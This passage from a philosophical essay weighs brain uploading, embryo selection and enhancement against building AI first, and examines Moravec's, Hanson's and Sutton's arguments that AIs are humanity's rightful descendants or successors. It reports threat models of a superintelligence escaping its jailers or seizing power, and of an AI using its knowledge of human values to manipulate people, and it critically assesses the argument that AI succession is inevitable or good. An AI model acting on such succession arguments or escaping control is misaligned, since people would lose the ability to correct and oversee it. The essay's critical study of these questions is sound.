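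A good result would be harder to interpret, because a patient with perfect replacements would say that everything was normal whether or not she still felt anything. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, hopes that trying to emulate brains could help settle philosophical questions about the mind. It might settle some, such as how much detail intelligent behaviour requires, but an upload's statement that it was conscious would not settle whether it was.

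People disagree even about whether the virtual fly is conscious. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal". He also said nobody knows what its experience is. Mineault flatly denies that virtual fly brains are conscious. He has good evidence that they are crude copies, but that alone doesn't prove they feel nothing.

Uploading starts from a human mind, but whether it enhances that person or creates a successor depends on whether the upload is conscious and whether it is the same person. Suppose a woman is uploaded. If she wakes up in the computer, uploading has enhanced her. If a new person wakes up with her memories, she has died and left a successor, though one far more like her than a child would be. If nobody wakes up, a machine that talks like her has replaced her. Her family and colleagues could not tell which of these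 had happened.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that uploading is irrational because we can't be sure that running a program is enough for a mind. If it isn't, as Searle claims, uploading kills you. If it is, you gain a lot, but you would probably have had a good life without uploading, given the medicine available by then.

Agar's argument depends on how much a person could gain by uploading. Suppose a healthy woman expects 50 more good years if she refuses and 1,000 if she uploads and survives. If she cares only about the number of years, she should upload if she thinks her chance of surviving is above 5 per cent. Agar can reply that the later years may be worth less to her, or that medicine might give her centuries without uploading. Neither reply gives a reason to refuse to someone who will die next week of something doctors can't cure, because he has very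 little to lose, like Bernal's physiologist with the broken neck.

### Whether becoming posthuman is good for you

Even someone who was sure of surviving might not want to become a very different kind of being. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be very good for us. He discusses three capacities that could go beyond human limits: staying healthy, thinking and feeling.

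Bostrom starts from things people already want. Almost everyone would rather be healthy than ill, and people who understand mathematics or love music are usually glad that they can. If a little more of these capacities is good for us, it would be strange if the benefit stopped exactly at the highest level any human has reached. Bostrom imagines someone who improves gradually, enjoys each step, and at age 170 feels stronger than ever and listens to music that is far better than Mozart's.

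This is a better argument than Bernal's prediction that people will come to want whatever they turn into, because a music lover already has a reason to want to hear more in music. Bostrom also considers whether the change would destroy the person's identity, commitments or way of life. He replies that children change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think growing up kills them. Some people may have commitments that only a human could keep, but he claims only that becoming posthuman could be good for us, which allows for many cases where it wouldn't be.

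Agar accepts moderate enhancement but thinks radical enhancement would make us lose much of what we value. He argues that some experiences are valuable to us because we are human. A radically enhanced being might not care about or miss them, but that would be no comfort to us now. He compares this to how we care about our own families without believing they are objectively better than other people's.

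The emulated physicist illustrates his worry. If her husband has not uploaded, she has to wait almost three hours of her own time for him to finish a ten-second remark. She could slow herself down to his speed for dinner, but her colleagues would get weeks of work done while she ate. She might well stay married for a while out of loyalty, but it is harder to believe that she would after a thousand subjective years, when he would be one year older.

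Bostrom could answer that the physicist's husband should upload too, or that she should choose a slower speed. Either choice would protect this marriage, but the answer supports Agar's view that it matters how far and how fast people change. Agar, however, shows only that something valuable would be lost. People accept losses like this when they emigrate or have children, and sometimes they are right to. The physicist has to use the values she has now to weigh her marriage against discoveries she can't yet understand.

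An uploaded person could save a copy of herself before each change to her mind, then run it centuries later and ask what it thought of her. If the copy was horrified, she would know that her old self would have refused the changes. But she would be free to ignore it, and by then she might not understand why it was upset.

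## Whether to enhance people or build AI first

Embryo selection, brain implants and uploading are all a long way from producing a superintelligence, and AI may get there sooner. Transhumanists disagree about how to respond. Some want to enhance people before anyone builds a superintelligent machine, because ordinary people may not be clever enough to make one safe. Others want to build the machine first and have it invent the enhancements.

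### Vinge's four means to superhuman intelligence

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

1. Programmers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network might wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman mind.
3. Interfaces might join people to computers so closely that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
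4. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The first three depend on computer hardware, whose steady progress led Vinge to say in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He was also more confident because there were four means and only one has to work. *SRG 4* draws a similar lesson from the several paths in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but adds that most of them probably lead to machine superintelligence in the end.

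Vinge thought intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier route to superintelligence than AI alone, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in developing a human mind. Engineers could improve that mind without first working out what a mind is. Some of the projects he suggested were modest, such as the human–computer chess teams that Kasparov tried five years later. He also thought a direct brain link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help people disabled by strokes. Neuralink's best reported rate for cursor control is still less than a tenth of that.

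This argument is strongest for small improvements. Starting with a working brain helps a great deal when the goal is to make it slightly better, but surgeons can change very little of it without doing harm. Programmers can copy, enlarge and retrain an AI as often as they can afford to.

The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that humans would "become their own successors", because remembering their origins would temper any injustice they did. He had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but admitted that he hadn't. He thought enhancing individuals would create a "rather sinister elite" who kept their rivalrous instincts, and that a mind built from scratch might be gentler without them. But evolution also gave people sympathy, and a mind built from scratch might lack that too.

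Vinge doubted that anyone could hold AI back while enhancement caught up. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a government forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also did not think people could keep a superintelligence locked up. He compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, and who would surely escape eventually. If he was right, people can influence the conditions under which superintelligence arrives, but they cannot delay it until they feel ready.

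### Why Yudkowsky chose AI in 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, considered both routes at the start of his career and decided to work on AI. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains that he chose AI mainly because he didn't expect anyone to enhance people beyond the human range soon enough to affect the development of self-improving AI.

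He examines an extreme case, in which someone nervous about AI wants to upload people and upgrade them before anyone builds one. He thinks the necessary technologies would almost certainly arrive in the wrong order:

1. Emulating a brain takes far more computing power than the brain itself has, because the computer must reproduce every accident of biology that affects thought.
2. Anyone who can scan a brain well enough to run it will have had detailed pictures of working neural circuits for years.
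3. Making the upload more intelligent requires an understanding of how those circuits produce intelligence.
4. People with that much computing power and knowledge could already build an AI.

Yudkowsky compares enhancing humans to enlarging a living bird, through small changes that never injure it, until it is as big and fast as a Boeing 747. He says building the aeroplane would be easier. So far he has been right that AI would come before enhancement, though AI needed even less knowledge of the brain than he assumed. Developers produced today's systems by training large artificial networks on data, without first finding out how real neural circuits work.

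Yudkowsky also doubted that enhancement would be safe. The brain did not evolve to be modified, and even a change in the balance of its chemical signals can bring on schizophrenia. An enhanced person who went mad or was wicked might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky thought engineers could design an AI from the beginning to keep its goals as it improved itself, with a margin of safety that no brain has, although they would have to give it all the moral complexity that a kind person already has.

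In the chapter, Yudkowsky says he might change jobs if someone found a way to enhance people that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter. Since no one knows which is easier, he concludes that work on making AI safe shouldn't wait for enhanced people to do it. Starting now would do no harm if AI turned out to be much harder than enhancement, but those who waited might all die if it turned out to be easier.

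### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that governments must stop the development of superintelligence. On the book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* suggests using the time this would gain to enhance researchers until they are one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, then giving them years or decades to solve alignment.

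Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell whether they knew how to turn lead into gold or only felt that they knew. An alchemist could fail and try again, but a mistake about superintelligence might kill everyone. This is why they want enhanced researchers, who they hope would notice their own rationalisations and expect an idea to work only when it does. Einstein comes closest to this among unenhanced people, since he worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could check it with clocks in orbit.

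Yudkowsky has hardly changed his estimate of how quickly enhancement would come. He and Soares say enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that even researchers well beyond Einstein's level probably couldn't solve alignment during an arms race. But he has become much more pessimistic about AI. In 2008 he thought fallible humans had a chance of making a safe AI if they understood exactly what they were building. He already feared that neural networks, whose users can't see how they reach a decision, might become powerful without becoming a sound basis for safe AI. He and Soares believe this has happened. They say companies now grow AIs rather than build them, and they want enhanced researchers to learn to build them.

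Yudkowsky's political advice changed as well. In his 2008 chapter, he classed giving up a dangerous technology among strategies that need everyone's agreement, and called such strategies impossible. He no longer thinks ordinary people can solve the technical problem, and his new plan begins with a worldwide halt, the kind of strategy he had ruled out.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on MIRI's research to outline how a halt might work. A treaty would set up an international body to monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict research. Scher compares it to arms control and accepts that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

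AI companies propose using AI systems for alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Their own plan to enhance human researchers has a similar problem, because ordinary governments could not verify an enhanced team's claim to have a safe design. They would have to trust the team because its members are human, with the same kind of brain and much the same emotions as everyone else. This is a better reason for trust than any reason to trust current AI, but it becomes weaker the further researchers go beyond the human range.

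### Bostrom on which should come first

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that even if people cannot prevent a technology, they may be able to influence when it arrives relative to others. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, a policy he calls differential technological development. He also distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, grows with the time humanity spends exposed to it. A step risk comes from a particular transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and depends on how well people have prepared for it.

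Enhanced people would probably develop AI sooner, leaving fewer years to prepare. Bostrom still expects enhancement to help on balance. Developers can make AI more capable by trial and error, but making a superintelligence safe takes foresight, and he thinks greater intelligence would help more with safety.

Bostrom is less sure about whole brain emulation. If emulations came first, they would start with human motives, and people might understand them better than an unfamiliar AI. But emulations would probably go on to build AI, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions. For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if AI comes first, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10 per cent risk of its own but cuts the later risk from AI to 12 per cent. The total risk is then about 21 per cent (1 − 0.90 × 0.88), slightly worse than without emulations. If the risk from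 AI were instead 60 per cent and emulations reduced it by the same proportion, to 36 per cent, the total would fall to about 42 per cent. Bostrom therefore thinks developing emulations first is attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about how ordinary humans would handle AI.

Research on emulation could also backfire. Scientists who understood only part of how the brain works might use that knowledge to build an AI that borrowed some of the brain's methods without copying any person's values. Bostrom thinks such an AI could be more dangerous than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch, so trying to get emulations first might produce the most dangerous of the three.

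### Letting AI deliver the enhancement

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, favours building AI first. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggests that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) says that this progress might include ways to increase human intelligence. He hopes people will use such methods responsibly, but warns that efforts to make people smarter could also make them unstable or power-seeking. He considers a halt to AI development unworkable, because other companies would continue if one stopped, and authoritarian states would continue if the democracies stopped.

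Someone who wants enhancement for its own sake has good reason to like this plan, since AI might find in a few years what would take biologists a century. But it does not provide the safeguard that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because the enhanced people would appear only after ordinary people had already had to align the powerful AI. Companies could try to build AI that is very good at biology and not dangerous in other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that such narrow AI might speed up enhancement, but they still want the race to superintelligence stopped.

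Solving alignment would not remove every reason for enhancement. *We have to Upgrade* argues that an AI which faithfully obeys humans would give awful people far more power to do awful things, and that people aren't wise enough to handle even the technology they have now. It proposes that humans stay in control of AI long enough to upgrade themselves. But if people are that unwise, they may also choose their upgrades badly.

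In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines how soon to build superintelligence from the point of view of people alive today. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Everyone now living will die of ageing or something else unless medicine improves dramatically, and superintelligence might prevent those deaths. Bostrom finds that, from this point of view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best policy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

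A simplified calculation shows when waiting for enhanced people would benefit those alive today, about a sixth of whom will probably die within twenty years. Suppose superintelligence built now has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone, leaving a typical person a 70 per cent chance of benefiting. If a twenty-year wait cut the risk to 10 per cent, that person's chance would rise to 75 per cent (five-sixths of 90). If the wait cut the risk only to 20 per cent, the chance would fall to about 67 per cent, which is worse than not waiting. But for someone who puts the present risk at 95 per cent, as a reader persuaded by Yudkowsky might, even a reduction to 90 per cent would raise the chance from 5 to about 8 per cent. People who care only about those now alive can therefore still favour a long delay if they think the danger is great enough.

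Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* a "striking evolution" from the caution of Bostrom's 2014 book, but he changed the question he was asking at least as much as his answer. In the forum version of the paper, he says that he had planned to analyse timing from an impersonal standpoint too, aiming to minimise the risk of human extinction, but left this for later work. On the total view, losing all future generations would matter far more than a twenty-year delay. When a reader feared that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed, Bostrom replied in the comments that he would not endorse its standpoint all things considered.

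In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks both Bostrom's paper and a recent essay by Amodei, calling their acceleration of AI abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, Häggström could gain a good deal from an early cure for ageing, but he thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. He and Bostrom could agree about whose lives matter and still reach opposite conclusions about the surgery, because Häggström's estimate of the danger is higher.

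### Twenty years to grow up

A child selected as an embryo in 2027 would turn 20 in about 2047 and need several more years to become a researcher. Even great talent takes years to develop. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that Mozart, who was composing at four, took another 13 years to write his outstanding symphonies.

AI is developing much faster than children do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a figure of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. By May 2026, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, tested that March, was at least 16 hours, the most that its tasks can reliably measure and more than 250 times the GPT-4 figure. A child born from an embryo implanted when GPT-4 was released would have been two years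 old when Mythos Preview was tested. METR's tests mostly involve software, so they don't show how close AI is to superintelligence.

AI forecasts differ enough to affect this choice. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a child born in late 2027 would still be a baby. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, when the child would be about five. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, when the child would be 22. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But if that expert is right, children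 selected soon could reach adulthood before artificial general intelligence arrives.

Choosing the best of ten embryos with current genetic scores adds perhaps 6 IQ points, too few to produce the people Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal at many people seven standard deviations, or 105 IQ points, above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Only something like iterated selection could come near that goal. If laboratories had the technique ready in 2035 and needed two and a half years for five rounds, the first children would be born in about 2038 and would be 30 in 2068. A halt to AI development that began in 2026 would have to last more than forty years for them to become experienced researchers, and longer for them to do the work.

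The slowdowns under discussion in 2026 fall well short of a halt lasting decades. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Later that month it paused training of its latest models without giving an end date, but the Associated Press reported that the company intended to resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

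Some international agreements have lasted as long as the enhancement plan would need. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, but four states outside it now have nuclear weapons. A treaty against superintelligence might fail completely if a single country or company broke it. It would also become harder to maintain over forty years, because improvements in chips and training methods would mean a secret project needed fewer resources each year.

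### Enhancing adults

Enhancing people who are already trained would avoid most of the delay. Yudkowsky has suggested trying gene therapy in adults, though he admits it is unlikely to work. Doctors would put gene-editing tools into the brain to change many of the variants that polygenic scores use.

Editing genes in an adult's brain would be much harder than editing an embryo, where one change is copied into every cell as the child grows. In an adult, the editing tools would have to reach billions of neurons separately. Some variants probably affect intelligence by shaping the brain before birth or in childhood, so changing them later would do little. Suppose a set of edits would add 15 IQ points if made in an embryo. If half the effect depends on early development, and the tools reach half the relevant cells, the gain might be under 4 points. Each extra edit would also add to the risk of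 damaging a brain that already works well.

Implants avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but so far they have restored lost abilities without improving the kind of thinking that alignment seems to need. Uploading could turn an experienced researcher into thousands of fast copies, but nobody knows how to do it yet. Drugs already exist, but Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that caffeine will not make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein. He proposed that if such a method can't produce a mind beyond the present human limit, we should ask whether the same money would do more good if spent on finding an extremely clever living person and setting them to work on the problem.

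### Wiser people or only faster builders

Smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay by someone who works on enhancement, considers this worry and concludes that enhancement probably lowers the risk of extinction. It first uses the reversal test to argue that, since making people less intelligent would not lower that risk, making them more intelligent probably would.

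The test is less convincing here than when it is applied to whether intelligence is good for people in general, because the danger depends on a race between those making AI more capable and those making it safe. Suppose that, at the present rate, dangerous AI is ten years away and a solution to alignment is forty years away. If enhancement made both groups twice as productive, the AI would arrive in five years and the solution in twenty, still fifteen years too late. The solution would come first only if enhancement sped up alignment more than four times as much as it sped up AI. That ratio would matter much less if AI development were halted, because any progress on alignment would then be a gain.

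*HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that greater intelligence would help people make AI safe more than it would help them make AI powerful. Building a beneficial AI takes more understanding than building a destructive one, just as operating on a patient successfully takes more knowledge than cutting one open. People trying to make AI powerful can also learn from each failure that doesn't kill them, whereas those trying to make a superintelligence safe may get only one attempt. This agrees with Bostrom's reasoning and is the best argument that enhancement would help the two groups unequally, but it doesn't establish that the difference would be as large as fourfold.

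The essay also predicts that smarter AI researchers would see the danger and stop. Some might, but in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three companies kept building more capable systems. Their leaders evidently knew there was a risk. People who understand the risk can still keep going because of competition or because they believe a rival would be more careless.

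Psychological research gives another reason for doubt. In a 2013 review, Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak found that more intelligent people were hardly less prone to myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favour of what one already believes. Yudkowsky and Soares hope enhanced researchers would correct this fault, among others, in themselves. The finding comes from people within the normal range of intelligence and may not hold far above it, but it does not support the idea that a higher IQ automatically brings wisdom. The *Overview* lists wisdom and judgement among the qualities to enhance, along with memory and speed. However, researchers have large genetic studies of test scores but nothing comparable for wisdom.

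One reply in *HIA and X-risk part 1* is that wisdom is itself a difficult intellectual task. Judging well means foreseeing consequences and understanding other people, and changing a society's values requires new ideas about how to do it. This is partly right, because a more intelligent person could do these things better if they tried. But they would also have to want to, and they might instead put the effort into a career at an AI company.

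Wide access might reduce that danger. According to the same essay, most people don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, so if everyone became more capable, the majority could more easily restrain the few who try. An enhancement available only to a few might instead help them escape regulation, which is close to Vinge's fear of an elite. A secret or exclusive programme would therefore be more dangerous than a public one, though a public programme big enough to change the balance of a whole society would take at least a generation.

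Yudkowsky and Soares propose a much smaller group, and they accept that people can reasonably worry that it might seize power. Their safeguards are to choose people who are already visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. Adults can show by their conduct that they are altruistic, but nobody can yet enhance them enough. The strongest methods now in prospect would work only on embryos, and no one can tell what kind of people embryos will become.

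## AI as humanity's descendants

AI may well outpace every method of enhancing people, and machines could then run the world in our place. Some writers deny that this would be a defeat, because they think of AIs as our children, who would inherit the world from us much as each generation inherits it from the last.

How reassuring this is depends on what our AI descendants inherit from us. Suppose a company trains an AI on everything people have ever written. The AI can explain grief and set out the case for democracy, but it doesn't care about either. Its only goal is to acquire more computing power. It would share our knowledge but none of our concerns, and some advocates of AI inheritance would have no reason to welcome it.

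### Moravec's genetic takeover

Moravec gave the idea its usual name in *Mind Children*. In a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's* *Mind Children*, he foresees a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he doesn't mean it as a warning. He argues that people inherit genes through DNA, and knowledge, skills and customs from other people, libraries and computers. Human beings are still needed to sustain culture, but machines do more of that work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they can pass our culture on without us.

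Moravec calls this a genetic takeover, a phrase he borrowed from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. Cairns-Smith suggested that the first living things were clay crystals, which used carbon compounds until those compounds could reproduce on their own. The comparison isn't very comforting for humans, because no clay organisms survive today.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec predicts a long, comfortable retirement for the "original-model human race". Governments would tax robot-run companies and pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Only humans would ever have the vote. Engineers would build laws protecting people into the companies' motives, so that the machines had no desire to cheat, and law-abiding companies would join forces against any that broke those laws. In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt sums up Moravec's attitude by saying he isn't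 worried because the robots will love us.

This is a serious answer to the danger, but it amounts to solving alignment. It also makes the machines sound less like heirs. Moravec says people should have few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers can make them enjoy it, but few parents would plan that for a child. Perhaps the machines could serve first and inherit later, but somebody would have to decide when to release them, and they would have to keep caring about people afterwards.

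Elsewhere Moravec suggests that the choice of heir hardly matters. In a text quoted in the mailing-list message *Re: Moravec article available*, he argues that any lineage slowly changes to meet short-term demands, until it reaches a form that many different ancestors could have produced. He concludes that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry our heritage forward alone or alongside copies of us. If he is right, the distant future will owe very little to humanity, because a civilisation that began on another planet would have ended up with the same descendants. His argument may be a reason not to mind who comes after us, but it does little to justify calling them our heirs.

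In *After Life* (1989), Moravec finds it disappointing to think of our artificial progeny upstaging us, and he offers his brain transfer as a way to join them.

### Minsky on "us" and "them"

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) took up Moravec's phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*. He thought human intelligence had reached a plateau, since it isn't obvious that Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes. He therefore expected people to extend their brains and eventually replace every part of them. Because people would be making themselves into machines, he saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace "us".

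This is a good argument about people who become machines, but it doesn't apply to a robot that engineers build from scratch, which was never human. Minsky calls both "mind-children". A woman who had replaced her brain piece by piece might feel more comfortable with robots than we do, but she could still lose everything to one.

He has another argument that does cover new minds. Biological evolution can't pass on what a parent has learned, but designers can give a machine whatever they like. Minsky cites experiments in which nobody learned and retained more than about 2 bits per second for long. Twelve hours a day at that rate for a hundred years comes to about three billion bits (2 × 43,200 × 36,500), which would fit on a compact disc. Moravec puts the useful information in human DNA at about a billion bits. If both estimates are roughly right, a person could learn about three times as much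 in a lifetime as DNA passes on. A child gets only the part of that learning its parents have time to teach, while a machine could inherit all of it.

Minsky also thinks that ethics has concentrated too much on individuals, and he wants to consider the rights of larger things, such as cultures and sciences. Someone who cares mainly about the growth of science has a strong reason to welcome machines that are better at it. The essay ends by saying that we owe our minds to every creature that took part in the struggle of evolution, and that we must see that their work doesn't end in "meaningless waste". But this debt could equally be a reason to keep human beings alive, since that struggle produced us.

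It is hard to imagine giving Minsky's mind-children the upbringing that the word "children" suggests. He thought engineers could design them to think a million times faster than people do, so twenty years of growing up would take about ten and a half minutes. Anyone who wanted such a child to have good values would need to build them in beforehand. Minsky half acknowledges this when he asks, without answering, who should decide the children's attributes.

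In his informal polls, at least three quarters of his audiences thought human lives were already long enough, while his scientist friends wanted centuries more to work on their problems. If scientists alone chose what to pass on, the rest of humanity might not see its own values in the result.

### Hanson's argument about descent

Moravec and Minsky could have meant "children" as a metaphor. Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote about emulated workers, means it literally. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he says that people who fear AI are treating their own descendants as hostile aliens, which he calls a "huge evolutionary mistake". He defends the claim more fully in the essay *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*:

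1. "Descendant" is a term in the general theory of Darwinian selection. A thing's descendants are later things that it causes to resemble it, and that tend to produce further things like themselves.
2. DNA is only one way to do this. People also shape one another's behaviour through culture, which has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years.
3. AIs are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they are able to inherit.
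4. So AIs are our descendants.
5. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and to be wary of rivals who exist alongside them, even similar ones.
6. Future AIs don't exist yet, so they are descendants and not rivals, and we should indulge them.

Hanson accepts some odd consequences of his definition of descendants. If you kick a pebble into other pebbles, their movements descend from yours. A novel descends from its author, and so do the novels it inspires. He thinks pebbles make poor descendants because they share few of your features and soon stop rolling. In his view, the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more from you, most need your support, do the least harm to your other descendants, and are most likely to spread widely in many possible futures. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these criteria.

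The first four steps are fairly persuasive if one accepts Hanson's definition of "descendant." One reader objected below the essay that few evolutionary biologists would accept it, because they use the word for biological offspring. That objection is mostly about wording. The definition's breadth is a larger problem. Under it, an army that learned its tactics from the people it conquered would partly descend from them, though the conquered people would have no reason to be glad of it.

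### From descent to a reason to care

The last two steps turn a claim about biology into advice. Hanson writes that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring your own generation over later ones, but selection doesn't approve or disapprove of anything. Selection explains why parents usually love their children, but it doesn't follow that we should want whatever spreads our traits. A man could leave more descendants by donating sperm as often as clinics allowed than by bringing up two children, and hardly anyone thinks he should.

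Even as a biological claim, the fifth step needs a limit. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a parent equally related to all her young gains nothing by favouring one if this harms the others too much. A bird that feeds one chick until two more starve will leave fewer grandchildren. Hanson's own standard includes a similar condition, since he prefers descendants that don't hurt the rest. Eight billion living people and their future children are also descendants of earlier humans, so favouring an AI that killed them would mean losing a very large number of other descendants.

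The sixth step depends on timing. Hanson compares AIs to people who might one day settle in space. He says it would be silly for everyone on Earth to forbid space travel in case the settlers' descendants attacked, because there are no space people to be rivals with before anyone leaves. But people can foresee a rivalry before it begins. Many who stay on Earth will also have grandchildren in space, and distance gives both groups some protection, whereas the people who build a superintelligence would have to live beside it.

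Another reader of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* replied that people rarely value descendants simply for being descendants. They love particular human beings they have relationships with, and care about humanity because other people can experience life as they do. Adoption partly supports Hanson, because adoptive parents love children who share none of their recent family's DNA, so genes aren't essential. But they love a particular child they have chosen and looked after, which is different from having a general duty to love anything that resembles them culturally. People might still become attached to AIs by living with them, but then the attachment would give them a reason to care, and descent would add little.

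Hanson's best reply is to ask why AIs should frighten us more than our human descendants do, since future people may also come to hold values that would horrify us. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the dispute. People worried about AI think that AIs are more likely than future humans to kill everyone or seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. Hanson denies both claims. The extra fear looks like prejudice against the unfamiliar if he is right, but there is a good reason for it if he is wrong about either. The disagreement is therefore largely about what AIs will do, which calling them descendants can't settle.

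As evidence, Hanson said in his 2023 article that developers monitor and test AI agents closely, so an AI would have to change suddenly and radically to try to kill everyone. He also thought AIs were at least decades from being able to replace people at most job tasks. That estimate looks much less certain now, because METR has since measured rapid growth in the length of tasks AIs can complete. Most importantly, he claimed that developers are giving AIs tendencies to value awe, love, friendship, law, democracy and liberty.

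Training on human writing clearly gives an AI knowledge of these things. In an interview with Carlsmith, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that GPT-4 could explain why it would be bad to turn the galaxy into paperclips. An AI needs that understanding to share our values, but it could also use it to manipulate us. Learning about a culture doesn't automatically pass on its values, since a historian can know a cruel empire's beliefs thoroughly and reject them all. Developers do also train AIs to act on good values, so Hanson's claim may turn out to be true, but that depends on how well the training works.

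### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks resisting AI successors is both wrong and hopeless. He argued this in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" and at a University of Toronto conference the same year. Mohammad Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton told the conference it was arrogant to presume human goals are best. Sutton wanted people to treat some advanced AIs, though not systems such as self-driving cars, more like citizens than tools. He thought keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that they might eventually assert their place as our "successors".

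Sutton set out the inevitability argument most clearly in a September 2025 interview with Patel:

1. Humanity has no government or organisation with a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

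He concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable. Because this includes augmented humans, his argument would be just as sound if enhanced people took over and no independent AI ever did.

The first premise is true but may not be enough. Countries can agree to forbid one thing without sharing a view of how to run the world. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, despite disagreeing about much else. AI would be much harder to give up than those chemicals, so Sutton may be right that no ban would last. But he also keeps warning people against one. In a 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he urged them to avoid centralised control based on fear. Nobody would need to avoid such control if it could never happen. He could answer that attempts at control would do damage before they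 failed, which is a reasonable worry but doesn't show that they must fail.

The second and third premises look plausible if "eventually" has no deadline. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that Sutton had put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. So far, people understand the largest AIs rather poorly, which suggests that developers may not need to understand intelligence to build it. This supports the inevitability argument but weakens another of Sutton's claims. He told Patel that AI begins an age of design, in which people make minds they understand, whereas they have always had children without knowing how minds work.

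The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Humans have gained power over chimpanzees, but the most intelligent humans seldom rule other people. Power also depends on wealth, armies and votes, and some very intelligent people don't want it. A far greater gap in intelligence might outweigh these factors. Even then, Moravec's pensioners would keep control of superior machines by deciding what the machines want. That might be impossible in practice, but Sutton would have to show that it is, and he argues instead that it would be wrong. If people gave up control on his advice, succession would result partly from their choice.

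At the Toronto conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google offered the reassurance that there are virtually no historical cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But people hunted New Zealand's moa, giant flightless birds, to extinction within a couple of centuries of arriving. They hunted them for food, without any hostility toward them. The speakers agreed that history includes unexpected reversals and that individual decisions can matter, which is hard to reconcile with a strict belief in inevitability.

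### Whether something inevitable is therefore good

Even if Sutton's four premises are all true, they don't show that succession is good, and he admitted to Patel that it could turn out well or badly. Someone will certainly take over from the owner of a family firm one day, and that gives her a reason to choose her successor carefully and perhaps to put off retiring. Similarly, AI's eventual rise could be certain while its date and character remained open.

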